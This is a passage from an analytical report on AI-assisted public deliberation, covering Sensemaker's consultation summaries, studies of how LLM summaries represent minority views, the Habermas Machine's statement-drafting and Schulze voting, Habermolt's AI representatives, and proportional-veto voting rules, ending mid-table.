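Moderation removed some comments before the LLM wrote anything. About a week before the consultation closed, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that residents had submitted about 5,500 comments and that moderation had removed more than a third, mainly for redundancy, leaving nearly 3,500.

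Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes three steps. The model first reads the comments and proposes topics and subtopics. It then assigns each comment to one or more of them, in batches. Finally it writes the report, whose parts draw on different information:

| Part of the report | What it draws on | Uses votes |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Summaries of the themes and topics | No |
| Themes, up to five per subtopic | The text of all comments in the subtopic | No |
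| Common ground and differences of opinion | A sample of comments with the clearest agreement or disagreement, each with at least 20 votes | Yes |
| Agreement label, from "low" to "high" | The share of comments that count as common ground, compared with other subtopics | Yes |

The section on common ground is the best protected, because votes alone determine which comments the model summarises there, and citations let readers look up each comment and its vote counts. The 20-vote minimum probably excluded few comments in Bowling Green, where the average comment received about 260 votes.

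The overview has no such protection, although it is the part most people are likely to read. The percentage beside a topic is the share of comments about it, not a measure of how many people approved them. The agreement labels are also easy to misread because they are relative. In a consultation with very high agreement, a subtopic labelled "low" could still consist mostly of popular comments.

The public summary of arts and culture, quoted in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, reports "strong support" for expanding what is on offer. If Sensemaker wrote that sentence as the documentation describes, the model inferred the support from what people wrote, though a reader would take the phrase as a voting result.

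Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, makes a similar leap in Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*. He suggests that data like the 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities, the most for any topic, could help set priorities. But moderators had removed redundant comments, so a hundred people with the same wish might have added only one idea to the total. Gorman's claim about redeveloping the riverfront is much stronger, because it rests on more than 80% positive feedback. The county has since approached the federal government about funding the redevelopment.

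Jigsaw's staff and automated raters checked the tool for hallucinations, meaning content the model made up. The documentation links to the code for the automated check but gives no results. Repeated runs put comments in the same topics about 90% of the time. At that rate, a second run on Bowling Green's 3,940 comments would move roughly 390 of them to different topics.

The published results from Bowling Green cover time saved and satisfaction. Google Cloud reports that the project team saved an average of 28 days of work and that 83% of surveyed residents expected the report to lead to a better plan. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* adds that 96% of local leaders found it easier to represent their community. None of these figures measures whether the summary left anyone out, since residents who liked the report could not easily tell what was missing from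 it.

### Measuring who is represented

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale. They wrote ten questions and recruited 300 Americans to answer each one in their own words, which gave 3,000 opinions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as what people think of tipping.

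Five LLMs then summarised subsets of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question before rating the summary from 1 to 5. They judged how well it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

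Paying people to rate every combination of opinion and summary would be too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the ratings. The model takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1. On held-out data, its representativeness scores had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 given five worked examples. A correlation of 0.47 is too weak to establish whether a summary represents a particular person, but averages over hundreds of people can still be informative.

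The researchers rescaled the data, so a rating of 1 corresponds to a score of 0.25 and a rating of 5 to 0.75. A difference of 0.01 in the score therefore equals 0.08 rating points.

The main benchmark covered 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Each model summarised between 10 and 300 opinions per question, three times, and the judge scored every summary against every opinion in its input. GPT-5-mini had the highest average across the four measures, at 0.622, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, at 0.550. These averages equal about 4.0 and 3.4 rating points, so even the weakest model did tolerably well for the average person.

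Scores rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues see this as a failure to use larger inputs, but it may not be one, because level scores from 100 to 300 opinions mean that one summary served three times as many people equally well. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference in a test of two models with up to 1,000 opinions, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings.

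### Two kinds of minority

An average can hide a group that the summary ignores. For a closer look, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect, and how AI had changed the participant's life. If $r(o,S)$ is the judge's representativeness score for opinion $o$ and summary $S$, the gap between a minority $A$ and everyone else $B$ is

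$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{o\in B} r(o,S)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{o\in A} r(o,S).$$

They defined the minority in two ways. The first definition covered participants who answered yes when asked whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US.

The second used the text. Software turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lay close together. It grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics. Within each group it calculated a local outlier factor,

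$$\text{LOF}(o)=\frac{1}{|N(o)|}\sum_{y\in N(o)}\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(o)},$$

where $N(o)$ is the set of the 20 nearest opinions and $\rho$ measures how densely opinions are packed around a point. A value well above 1 means that an opinion is more isolated than its neighbours are. The minority was the most isolated tenth of each group.

| Minority | Opinions summarised | Gap in score | Gap in rating points |
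|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described, tariffs | 1,000 | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-described, AI | 1,000 | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Outliers, tariffs | 1,000 | 0.03 on average | 0.24 |
| Outliers, AI | 1,000 | 0.04 on average | 0.32 |
| Outliers, all ten original questions | 300 each | 0.036 on average | 0.29 |
| Random groups, all ten original questions | 300 each | 0.001 on average | 0.01 |

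Every model represented self-described minorities less well on both questions. Most models in the study of 1,000 opinions also represented outliers less well, as did all 18 across the ten original questions, where their average gaps ranged from 0.031 to 0.040. The random groups were the same size as the outlier groups, so group size does not explain the difference.

The two definitions cover almost entirely different people. The reported overlap implies that roughly a tenth of the tariff participants and a fifth of the AI participants considered themselves a minority. It also implies that about 18 tariff participants and 26 AI participants met both definitions, compared with about 12 and 20 if the groups had been drawn at random. One participant who reported a minority opinion said that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and needed more data, which is a common view. Another, whose opinion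 was an outlier, praised AI for help with fermenting kombucha but did not feel unusual.

These examples make it less clear what the gap means. A summary of 1,000 opinions should probably leave out the kombucha, but justified representation protects groups of many people who share a view. If 20% of participants held the same opinion, expressed it in ordinary words and assumed that most Americans agreed, neither definition would count them as a minority. Leaving out their opinion would be much more worrying than leaving out a hobby.

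The measurement also has a weakness, because nobody in either minority rated a summary. The gaps come from the judge, which may give lower scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions even when the summary covers them. On two new questions, with 100 opinions and 100 raters each, the judge's correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The gaps are consistent across models and are good evidence that summaries fit unusual opinions less well, but weaker evidence that summaries leave out sizeable groups.

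### Comparing the arguments

A summary can also mislead, even if every sentence is accurate, by keeping the arguments for a proposal and dropping those against it. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, using European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008.

Each debate concerns a resolution with numbered provisions. An LLM labels which sentences in the transcript support or attack each provision or one another, which produces a graph. It then does the same for the summary. The provisions appear in both graphs, so the researchers can compare how strong each one looks in the debate and in the summary.

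The strength $\sigma$ of an argument depends on the arguments for and against it, much as in the social argumentation frameworks of the previous section, but without votes. Every speaker's argument starts at 0.2 and every provision at 0.5. For a provision $p$, the formula simplifies to

$$\sigma(p)=\frac12+\frac12\left[\prod_{b\ \text{attacks}\ p}\bigl(1-\sigma(b)\bigr)-\prod_{b\ \text{supports}\ p}\bigl(1-\sigma(b)\bigr)\right].$$

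With three supporting and three attacking arguments, each of strength 0.2, the provision's strength stays at 0.5. If a summary drops two of the attacks, the provision's strength rises to 0.64. A similarity score would hardly change, because everything left in the summary still resembles the debate.

Two Claude models, the larger Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, each summarised two debates. The table compares two standard measures with two of the new ones. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and the entailment score measures how far the source supports the summary's sentences. Balance is the share of provisions whose strength stays on the same side of 0.5, and accuracy is the share whose strength changes by at most 0.1.

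| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Balance | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The summaries' BERTScores barely differ. In the second debate, however, the strength of every provision in Haiku's summary was off by more than 0.1. The provision to continue the EU's Better Regulation programme had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku kept three supporting arguments and one attack, while Sonnet kept five supporting arguments and six attacks.

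The low scores probably exaggerate the problem. The balance test counts Sonnet's change from 0.47 to 0.54 as a failure, though the provision looks contested in both versions. The formula can also give long and short texts different strengths even when their balance of arguments is the same. A provision with 30 supporting and 15 attacking arguments, each of strength 0.2, has a strength of 0.517. A summary that keeps six supporting and three attacking arguments preserves the two-to-one balance, but the strength rises to 0.625 and the summary fails the accuracy test.

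The graphs contain errors. Haiku, which built them, classified 68% of test pairs correctly, and pairs of human coders agreed on only 77%. One of the "attacks" on the Better Regulation provision is a largely unrelated complaint that EU states hesitate over long-term energy and industrial policy. Cunningham and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and leave it to future studies to test whether readers agree with the scores. The method would suit consultations on a draft plan with numbered proposals, but not an open question like Bowling Green's, which has no provisions to compare.

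### Remedies

In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, the governance scholar Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI summaries should be faithful, preserve disagreement, let readers trace claims to the evidence, and let the people they represent contest them. These demands are sensible, but the essay doesn't test how to meet them.

Citing the source comments is the easiest safeguard to put into practice, and Sensemaker already does so for common ground and disagreement. Citations help readers catch invented or distorted claims but not omissions, because a comment left out of the summary has no citation. An organiser could publish the uncited comments, sorted by approval, which would at least make popular omissions easy to find.

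Letting participants contest the summary could reveal omissions directly, since people know what they said. But people with time and confidence are the most likely to object, and the organiser needs a rule for deciding which objections to accept. One option is to borrow the threshold from justified representation and revise the summary when enough participants endorse the same missing point. This reintroduces voting, and some systems go further by having participants rate and revise the text itself.

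Better instructions to the model might also help. Zhu and colleagues asked only for an overall summary and did not mention minority views, so the gaps in the summaries show what the model leaves out when it isn't told to include those views. They suggest that fairness constraints may improve coverage but did not test any.

Testing minority coverage has the most evidence behind it, but automatic testing isn't ready for general use. The automatic judge's correlation with human ratings drops to 0.20 on new questions, which is too low to certify a summary of a local planning consultation. Asking participants is more reliable. An organiser could show the draft to a random sample of them, have them rate how well it reflects their view, and compare the average ratings between opinion groups. If ratings within a group typically vary by about one point, detecting a gap of 0.3 points takes around 175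 people per group, but detecting a gap of a full point takes only 16. Most organisers could run the smaller test, and it would catch the worst omissions before the summary reaches an official.

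## How the Habermas Machine writes one statement for a group

In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, participants rank several AI-written drafts of a group statement, criticise the winning draft, and then rank a set of revisions. The aim is to find a statement that the group will endorse, rather than to summarise what everyone said. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

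### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler and colleagues worked with groups of about five people. A round deals with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. The machine produces four group statements.
3. Participants rate and rank the four, and a voting rule picks a winner from their rankings.
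4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine uses the opinions, the first winner and the critiques to write revised statements, which participants rank in the same way.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

Participants never talk to one another. Professional mediators call this a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party separately before making a proposal.

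Each statement that participants see has already won a simulated election. A version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate statements. A much smaller version then takes one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and scores how much that participant would agree with the statement. As in Remesh's model, the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely the participant is to prefer the higher-scoring statement.

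For each person, the machine sorts the 16 candidates by score to get a predicted ranking. The voting rule combines these rankings, and the machine shows the group only the winner. It runs this process four times to produce the four statements, so participants read only four of the 64 candidates it compares.

Both models learned from earlier rounds, in which 2,473 people discussed 1,630 questions. The drafting model trained on statements that people rated highly, and the scoring model trained on the rankings they gave.

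Predicted rankings are a form of imputation, but they do less harm here than on a platform that reports predicted votes as results, because participants cast real votes on the four finalists. The model could still discard a good draft, and participants would never know it existed.

### Picking a winner with the Schulze rule

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze rule, which compares statements in pairs. Suppose five participants rank four statements as follows.

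| Participants | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, A, B, C |

A beats B by four votes to one, B beats C by four to one, and C beats D by four to one. But D beats A by three to two, so majorities go round in a circle and no statement beats all the others. (A also beats C, and B beats D, by three to two.)

The Schulze rule resolves this with chains of victories. In a chain from $X$ to $Y$, each statement beats the next one, and the chain is as strong as its weakest victory. If $d(U,V)$ is the number of people who prefer $U$ to $V$, the strongest chain has strength

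$$p(X,Y)=\max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y}\ \min_{\text{links } U\to V} d(U,V),$$

or 0 if there is no chain. $X$ wins if $p(X,Y)\ge p(Y,X)$ for every other statement $Y$.

The chain from A through B and C to D has strength 4, because four people prefer each statement in it to the next. Only D beats A, with three of the five people preferring it, so no chain leading back to A can be stronger than 3. A therefore wins, even though it loses to D in a direct comparison.

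Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all 16. The rule also uses only how each voter ranks the statements, so a voter cannot gain influence by claiming to feel more strongly than others.

### Comparisons with human mediators and unrevised statements

DeepMind collected the data in 2023. The main experiments were these.

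| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 | People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Main experiments, three cohorts | 1,692 | People preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time |
| Revision with or without critiques | 245 | Statements that used the critiques ranked higher |
| Reading others' opinions, no mediator | 372 | Agreement within groups did not change |
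| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose about as much as in the main experiments |

These experiments and a panel of 155 outside raters involved about 3,100 people, so the reported total of 5,734 seems to include the people who supplied the training data.

In the first experiment, which had no critique round, a randomly chosen member of each group received some training and acted as mediator, earning a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements by a modest 56% to 44%, and the human mediators were amateurs, so the machine may not outperform a professional. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while people took several minutes.

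The machine also wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to prefer longer ones. They still endorsed its statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The paper's opening summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The closest result to that claim is that raters thought the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

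The experiment on critiques found that critiques improved the machine's statements. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a version of the machine that received them alongside statements from a version that did not. Participants ranked the statements produced with the critiques higher, even after controlling for length. Since everyone had written critiques, this preference was not merely the result of having worked on the statement.

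### How far opinions moved

Participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high" before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person moves from the minority to the majority, the group's score rises by 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to about one net switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

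Participants reported that their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. Some may simply have found the statement better written.

In the experiment without a mediator, participants rated one another's written opinions, and their agreement did not change. Exposure to other views therefore does not explain the convergence on its own. But these participants could not reply to one another, so the experiment does not compare the machine with a conversation. The paper's summary describes them as directly exchanging views, which suggests more interaction than there was. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather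 than from the AI in particular.

### Measuring the weight of minority views

In rounds that began with a disagreement, the larger side grew more often (29–32% of rounds) than the smaller side (20–26%). Tessler and colleagues measured where each statement fell between yes and no to find out whether the statements themselves favoured the majority.

Like Zhu and colleagues, they used software to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each question, they converted an explicit yes and an explicit no, and drew a line between the two. The position of any other text $t$ is its nearest point on that line. With 0 for no and 1 for yes, this is

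$$x(t)=\frac{(e_t-e_{\text{no}})\cdot(e_{\text{yes}}-e_{\text{no}})}{\lVert e_{\text{yes}}-e_{\text{no}}\rVert^2},$$

where $e_t$ is the text's list of numbers. They then modelled the position of a group statement $S$ as a weighted average of its members' opinions $o_i$:

$$x(S)\approx\sum_i w_i\,x(o_i),\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The minority's weight is the sum of $w_i$ over the people on the smaller side. The researchers estimated it separately for each kind of split, such as four to one or three to two, and averaged the results.

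The first statements gave minority opinions an average weight of 0.29, and the statements revised after the critiques gave them 0.36. If the majority's opinions all stood at 0.8 and the minority's at 0.3, these weights would put the first statement at 0.655 and the revised one at 0.62. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, so the first statements weighted them in proportion and the revised statements gave them more than their share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision takes those objections into account. Although the statements moved towards the minority, people's opinions moved, on balance, towards the majority.

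The measure captures only part of what a minority might care about, since positions on the line explained 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings. A vague statement may also land near the middle and appear to give the minority extra weight without including any of its reasons. The weights are averages, so they do not guarantee protection for the minority in any particular group.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

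Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. They did not hear from experts, as they would have in a normal assembly.

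Across the assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for national pride, a higher minimum wage and net-zero emissions also appeared to rise, but the evidence was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

If the machine's statements leaned towards yes, they could have caused these shifts. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how often the statements leaned that way and how many people in the group moved, but the test used only about 125 group discussions and could have missed a modest effect. Every group also used the machine, so nobody knows whether an ordinary discussion would have changed the same minds.

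### The developers' assessment in 2026

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) judges the machine against a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin described. Mass participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation are each achievable, but getting more of one tends to mean getting less of the others.

Tessler and colleagues credit the simulated election with most of the machine's success in winning endorsement. The election treats people equally only if the predicted rankings are equally accurate for everyone, and language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. They also acknowledge that the machine had no mechanism for varying its drafts beyond avoiding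 exact duplicates. This is a serious gap because no voting rule can choose a compromise that the model did not draft.

The experiments used groups of no more than five people. LLMs can now read thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that must satisfy thousands of people may be short and bland, and people would struggle to check whether it is based on opinions that nobody gave. The 2026 assessment proposes working in layers. A thousand residents would be split into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. Residents could inspect the text at each level.

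Merging statements in layers could also filter out the views of a minority spread across many tables. If 30% of residents hold a view and everyone is seated at random, those residents will be a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. The proportional weighting found in groups of five would have to persist through three rounds of merging. The assessment calls for tests of the layered approach.

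The machine contributes least to the quality of deliberation. It does not check facts, so its statement may repeat a false belief that the group shares. An AI assistant could brief participants beforehand or help them challenge one another's claims, but it could also steer their views. The machine also relies on people writing what they really think. Someone who learns how it responds could exaggerate an opinion to move the drafts closer to their own view, and the developers call for research on detecting and discouraging this.

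### AI representatives on Habermolt

Even with a fast mediator, people have to write, read and rank. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that hands these tasks to AI agents. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It then writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The platform uses the Schulze rule to pick the winner and recalculates it whenever something changes. It places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents review it.

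The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings only to choose which drafts people vote on, whereas Habermolt counts each agent's ranking as a vote. By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, which had written most of the site's 2,404 opinions across 140 discussions.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar, especially those written unprompted. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, unprompted opinions had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic replaces the information it has about the person. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview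 may already have more distinctive views.

Low and colleagues also used ten discussions to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. Two LLM judges assessed representativeness, meaning how often a statement suited an agent's user better than a statement from a single LLM call with an ordinary prompt. The judges also scored from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on the statement.

| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
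|---|---|---|
| One LLM call, ordinary prompt | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One LLM call, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |

They conclude that a statement cannot be both fully representative and fully actionable, because naming a deadline or a responsible body gives people something to reject. The size of this trade-off depends heavily on which model judges the statements. Specificity made a statement much less representative in the GPT model's ratings, but only slightly less in the Claude model's. Asking the users how well the statements represent them would be a better test.

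Users can correct anything their agent does, and a weekly email invites them to review an action. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or never looked, so a platform should not assume they approved.

### Whether the result is deliberation

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that finding words everyone accepts is different from deliberating. When people deliberate, they give one another reasons, respond to objections and come to understand what their opponents value. Users of the Habermas Machine deal only with software, which may find a compromise in wording that leaves the conflict unresolved. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants only supply opinions and evaluate texts, while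 the machine reconciles the opinions. The machine treats what people want as an input, although deliberation should help them work that out.

The reasons in participants' critiques reach the others through the revised statement, and some people changed their minds. But participants can't ask each other what they meant or challenge a weak argument. An experiment could test how much this matters by randomly assigning groups to use the machine, have a moderated conversation, or have a conversation and then use the machine.

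Sætra also objects that the experiments did not measure trust, empathy or respect between participants, which people may develop through the friction that the machine removes. The developers reply that privacy frees people from social pressure. In their surveys, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view. The developers add that a policy affects far more people than can meet in a room, but concede that an agreement may be harder to carry out if the parties do not trust one another. Their reply is convincing for a national consultation, where most participants would never have met, but much weaker for neighbours or parties to a conflict, who have to go on living with one another.

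Palomo Hernández argues that the machine cannot end a discussion by finding that people's positions are irreconcilable, even when they are. For Habermas, participants must be open to agreement, but deliberation can succeed without reaching it. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas rejected the association with the machine and told the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. The post also reports that DeepMind said it did not intend to use his name for any future project or service.

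The developers answer that common ground can include a clear account of disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that the statement is a proposal for people to debate further. This describes well how an organiser should use the machine, but not fully how it works. Its training rewards statements that people endorse, and its election always produces a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the candidates. Letting participants rank "we have no shared position" alongside the drafts would be an easy improvement.

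The Schulze rule does not add up satisfaction, so Palomo Hernández's charge that the machine simply maximises total satisfaction is less persuasive. The charge rests on a 2022 predecessor that averaged predicted agreement. The Schulze rule does count everyone equally, which Spang and Coeckelbergh treat as a problem in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. On asylum policy, for example, one member of a group may have far more to lose than the other four. An organiser could give that person's ranking more weight, but would then have to decide whose stakes are higher.

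Public attitudes to AI could also distort the process. Sætra worries that people will examine a statement less critically because a machine seems neutral. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that used it. If sceptics decline, even a balanced invitation list will produce a biased group.

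Grossi argues that people in a democracy should be able to retrace how a process led to its result. They can recount ballots, but they cannot in practice replicate the computation that produced an LLM's output, so nobody can justify that output to them. When the stakes are high, he would prefer a simpler algorithm that does roughly the same job, even if less well.

The objection applies to only part of the Habermas Machine. Anyone with the participants' rankings can recompute which of the four statements won, using the arithmetic in the example above, but they cannot trace why the machine offered those four. Someone with the model's weights and random settings might be able to reproduce the statements, but that would not explain why the model wrote them. Nobody can recompute a human mediator's thinking either, though citizens can question a mediator and hold that person responsible. Simpler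 software is not always easier to retrace, since Gelauff could not reconstruct Polis's opinion groups from the exported votes.

An organiser could reduce the problem by publishing all 64 drafts with their predicted rankings and letting participants add their own drafts to the final vote. The model would then no longer determine which statements people can vote on, and a participant who suspected that it had ranked a better compromise too low could look for it.

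## Testing whether a single statement is common ground

The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions their share of weight on average, but that doesn't guarantee them their share in any single discussion. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) therefore object to the system's use of the Schulze rule, which picks any statement that a majority prefers to each of the others, however much everyone else dislikes it.

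Suppose ten participants rank ten statements. Seven put statement X first and three put it last. X beats every other statement by seven votes to three, so it wins. X would still win if all ten participants ranked statement Y second, although Y would be a more natural candidate for common ground.

Tessler and colleagues note that an organiser could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence, because the machine counts votes in a separate step. It is harder to decide what the rule should guarantee.

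### A veto that grows with the group

Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, to test whether a statement is common ground. The core consists of the statements that no group of participants can block. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the same alternatives to it, and smaller groups need more alternatives. For example, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all rank the same set of more than 70% of the statements above it.

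An LLM can write a practically unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues replace the share of statements with a probability. Let $\mu(S)$ be the probability that the next statement the model writes belongs to the set $S$. A group $T$ blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set $S$ to it, and

$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon.$$

Raising the tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes it harder for a group to block a statement. A statement's critical $\varepsilon$ is the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it, so a value near 0 means the statement is good common ground.

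In the example, suppose the model is equally likely to write each of the ten statements. The three participants who rank X last all prefer the other nine, which have a total probability of 0.9. They need more than 0.7 to block X, so they can block it until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.2. No other group can block X at a higher $\varepsilon$, so the critical $\varepsilon$ of X is 0.2. The statement that everyone ranks second has a critical $\varepsilon$ of 0.

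The three could also block a statement they all rank ninth, but not one they all rank eighth. Under the core, a minority can therefore avoid the statements it likes least, but is not guaranteed its favourite.

Given a finite list of equally likely statements and everyone's rankings of them, a standard network-flow algorithm quickly finds the critical $\varepsilon$. The platform does not have to check every possible group of participants, of which there are about $10^{30}$ when a hundred people take part.

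### Voting by veto

A simple procedure always finds a statement in the core. It starts with one more statement than there are participants. Each participant in turn strikes out the remaining statement they like least, and the one left is chosen.

To see why no group can block the winner, suppose that a group $T$ tries. Each member struck out a statement while the winner was still available, so they liked that statement less than the winner. The $|T|$ statements they struck out, and the winner itself, therefore cannot be among those that the whole group prefers. This leaves at most $n-|T|$ of the $n+1$ statements, and

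$$\frac{n-|T|}{n+1}\le 1-\frac{|T|}{n},$$

so the group falls short of the threshold.

The same idea works for an unlimited supply of statements. Each participant strikes out their least favourite remaining statements, up to a total probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/n$. After everyone has had a turn, statements with a total probability of at least $\varepsilon$ remain, and no group can block any of them at a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of exactly 0, the core can be empty, for instance if there is an endless series of statements, each of which everyone prefers to the one before.

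The Habermas Machine could use this procedure in its simulated elections. With five participants and 16 drafts, the machine could strike out three drafts for each person, which would leave one. The guarantee would then apply to predicted preferences, which may be wrong. In the final vote on four statements, any two of the five participants could block a statement they both ranked last, but one participant alone could not. This rule and the Schulze method sometimes agree, as in the previous section's example of a circular majority, where the Schulze winner A is also the only statement in the core.

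### How many statements are enough

Chooi and colleagues extend voting by veto to large populations by sampling. The platform has an LLM write a batch of statements, then repeatedly picks a participant at random and asks them to strike out their least favourite, until one statement remains. To make the winner pass the test at tolerance $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the batch needs

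$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

statements. This number does not depend on how many people take part or how many statements the model could write. It is still very large. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the platform needs about 10,800 statements, and the first participant would have to find the worst of them all. The proof allows more room for sampling error than it needs to, and a tighter version could probably manage with about a quarter as many.

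No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the model writes only two statements, and half the participants prefer each. The statement that the model writes more often is in the core, and if its lead is large enough, the other is not. Finding out which is which is as hard as distinguishing a coin that lands heads slightly more than half the time from one that lands heads slightly less, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The platform also needs about that many answers from participants, by a similar argument with two nearly balanced populations.

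Producing a good statement is much easier than identifying it among the drafts. Each draft has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of passing at tolerance $\varepsilon$, so 30 drafts have at least a 95% chance of including one that passes at 0.1. The Habermas Machine's 16 drafts have at least an 81% chance at the same tolerance.

### Tests on simulated participants

Chooi and colleagues tested the rules on six political topics. For each topic, they drew 100 fictional Americans, called personas, from an existing collection. GPT-5 mini wrote one statement from each persona's perspective, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The voting rules received only 20 of the statements and 20 of the personas' rankings, but the researchers calculated the critical $\varepsilon$ of each winning statement from all 100 rankings.

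The comparison included plurality (the statement ranked first most often wins), the Borda count (a statement gets more points the higher each participant ranks it), Schulze and a variant of voting by veto. An LLM given varying amounts of information about the 20 personas also wrote new statements. The table shows the average critical $\varepsilon$, where lower is better.

| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics | Abortion, conservative personas only |
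|---|---|---|---|
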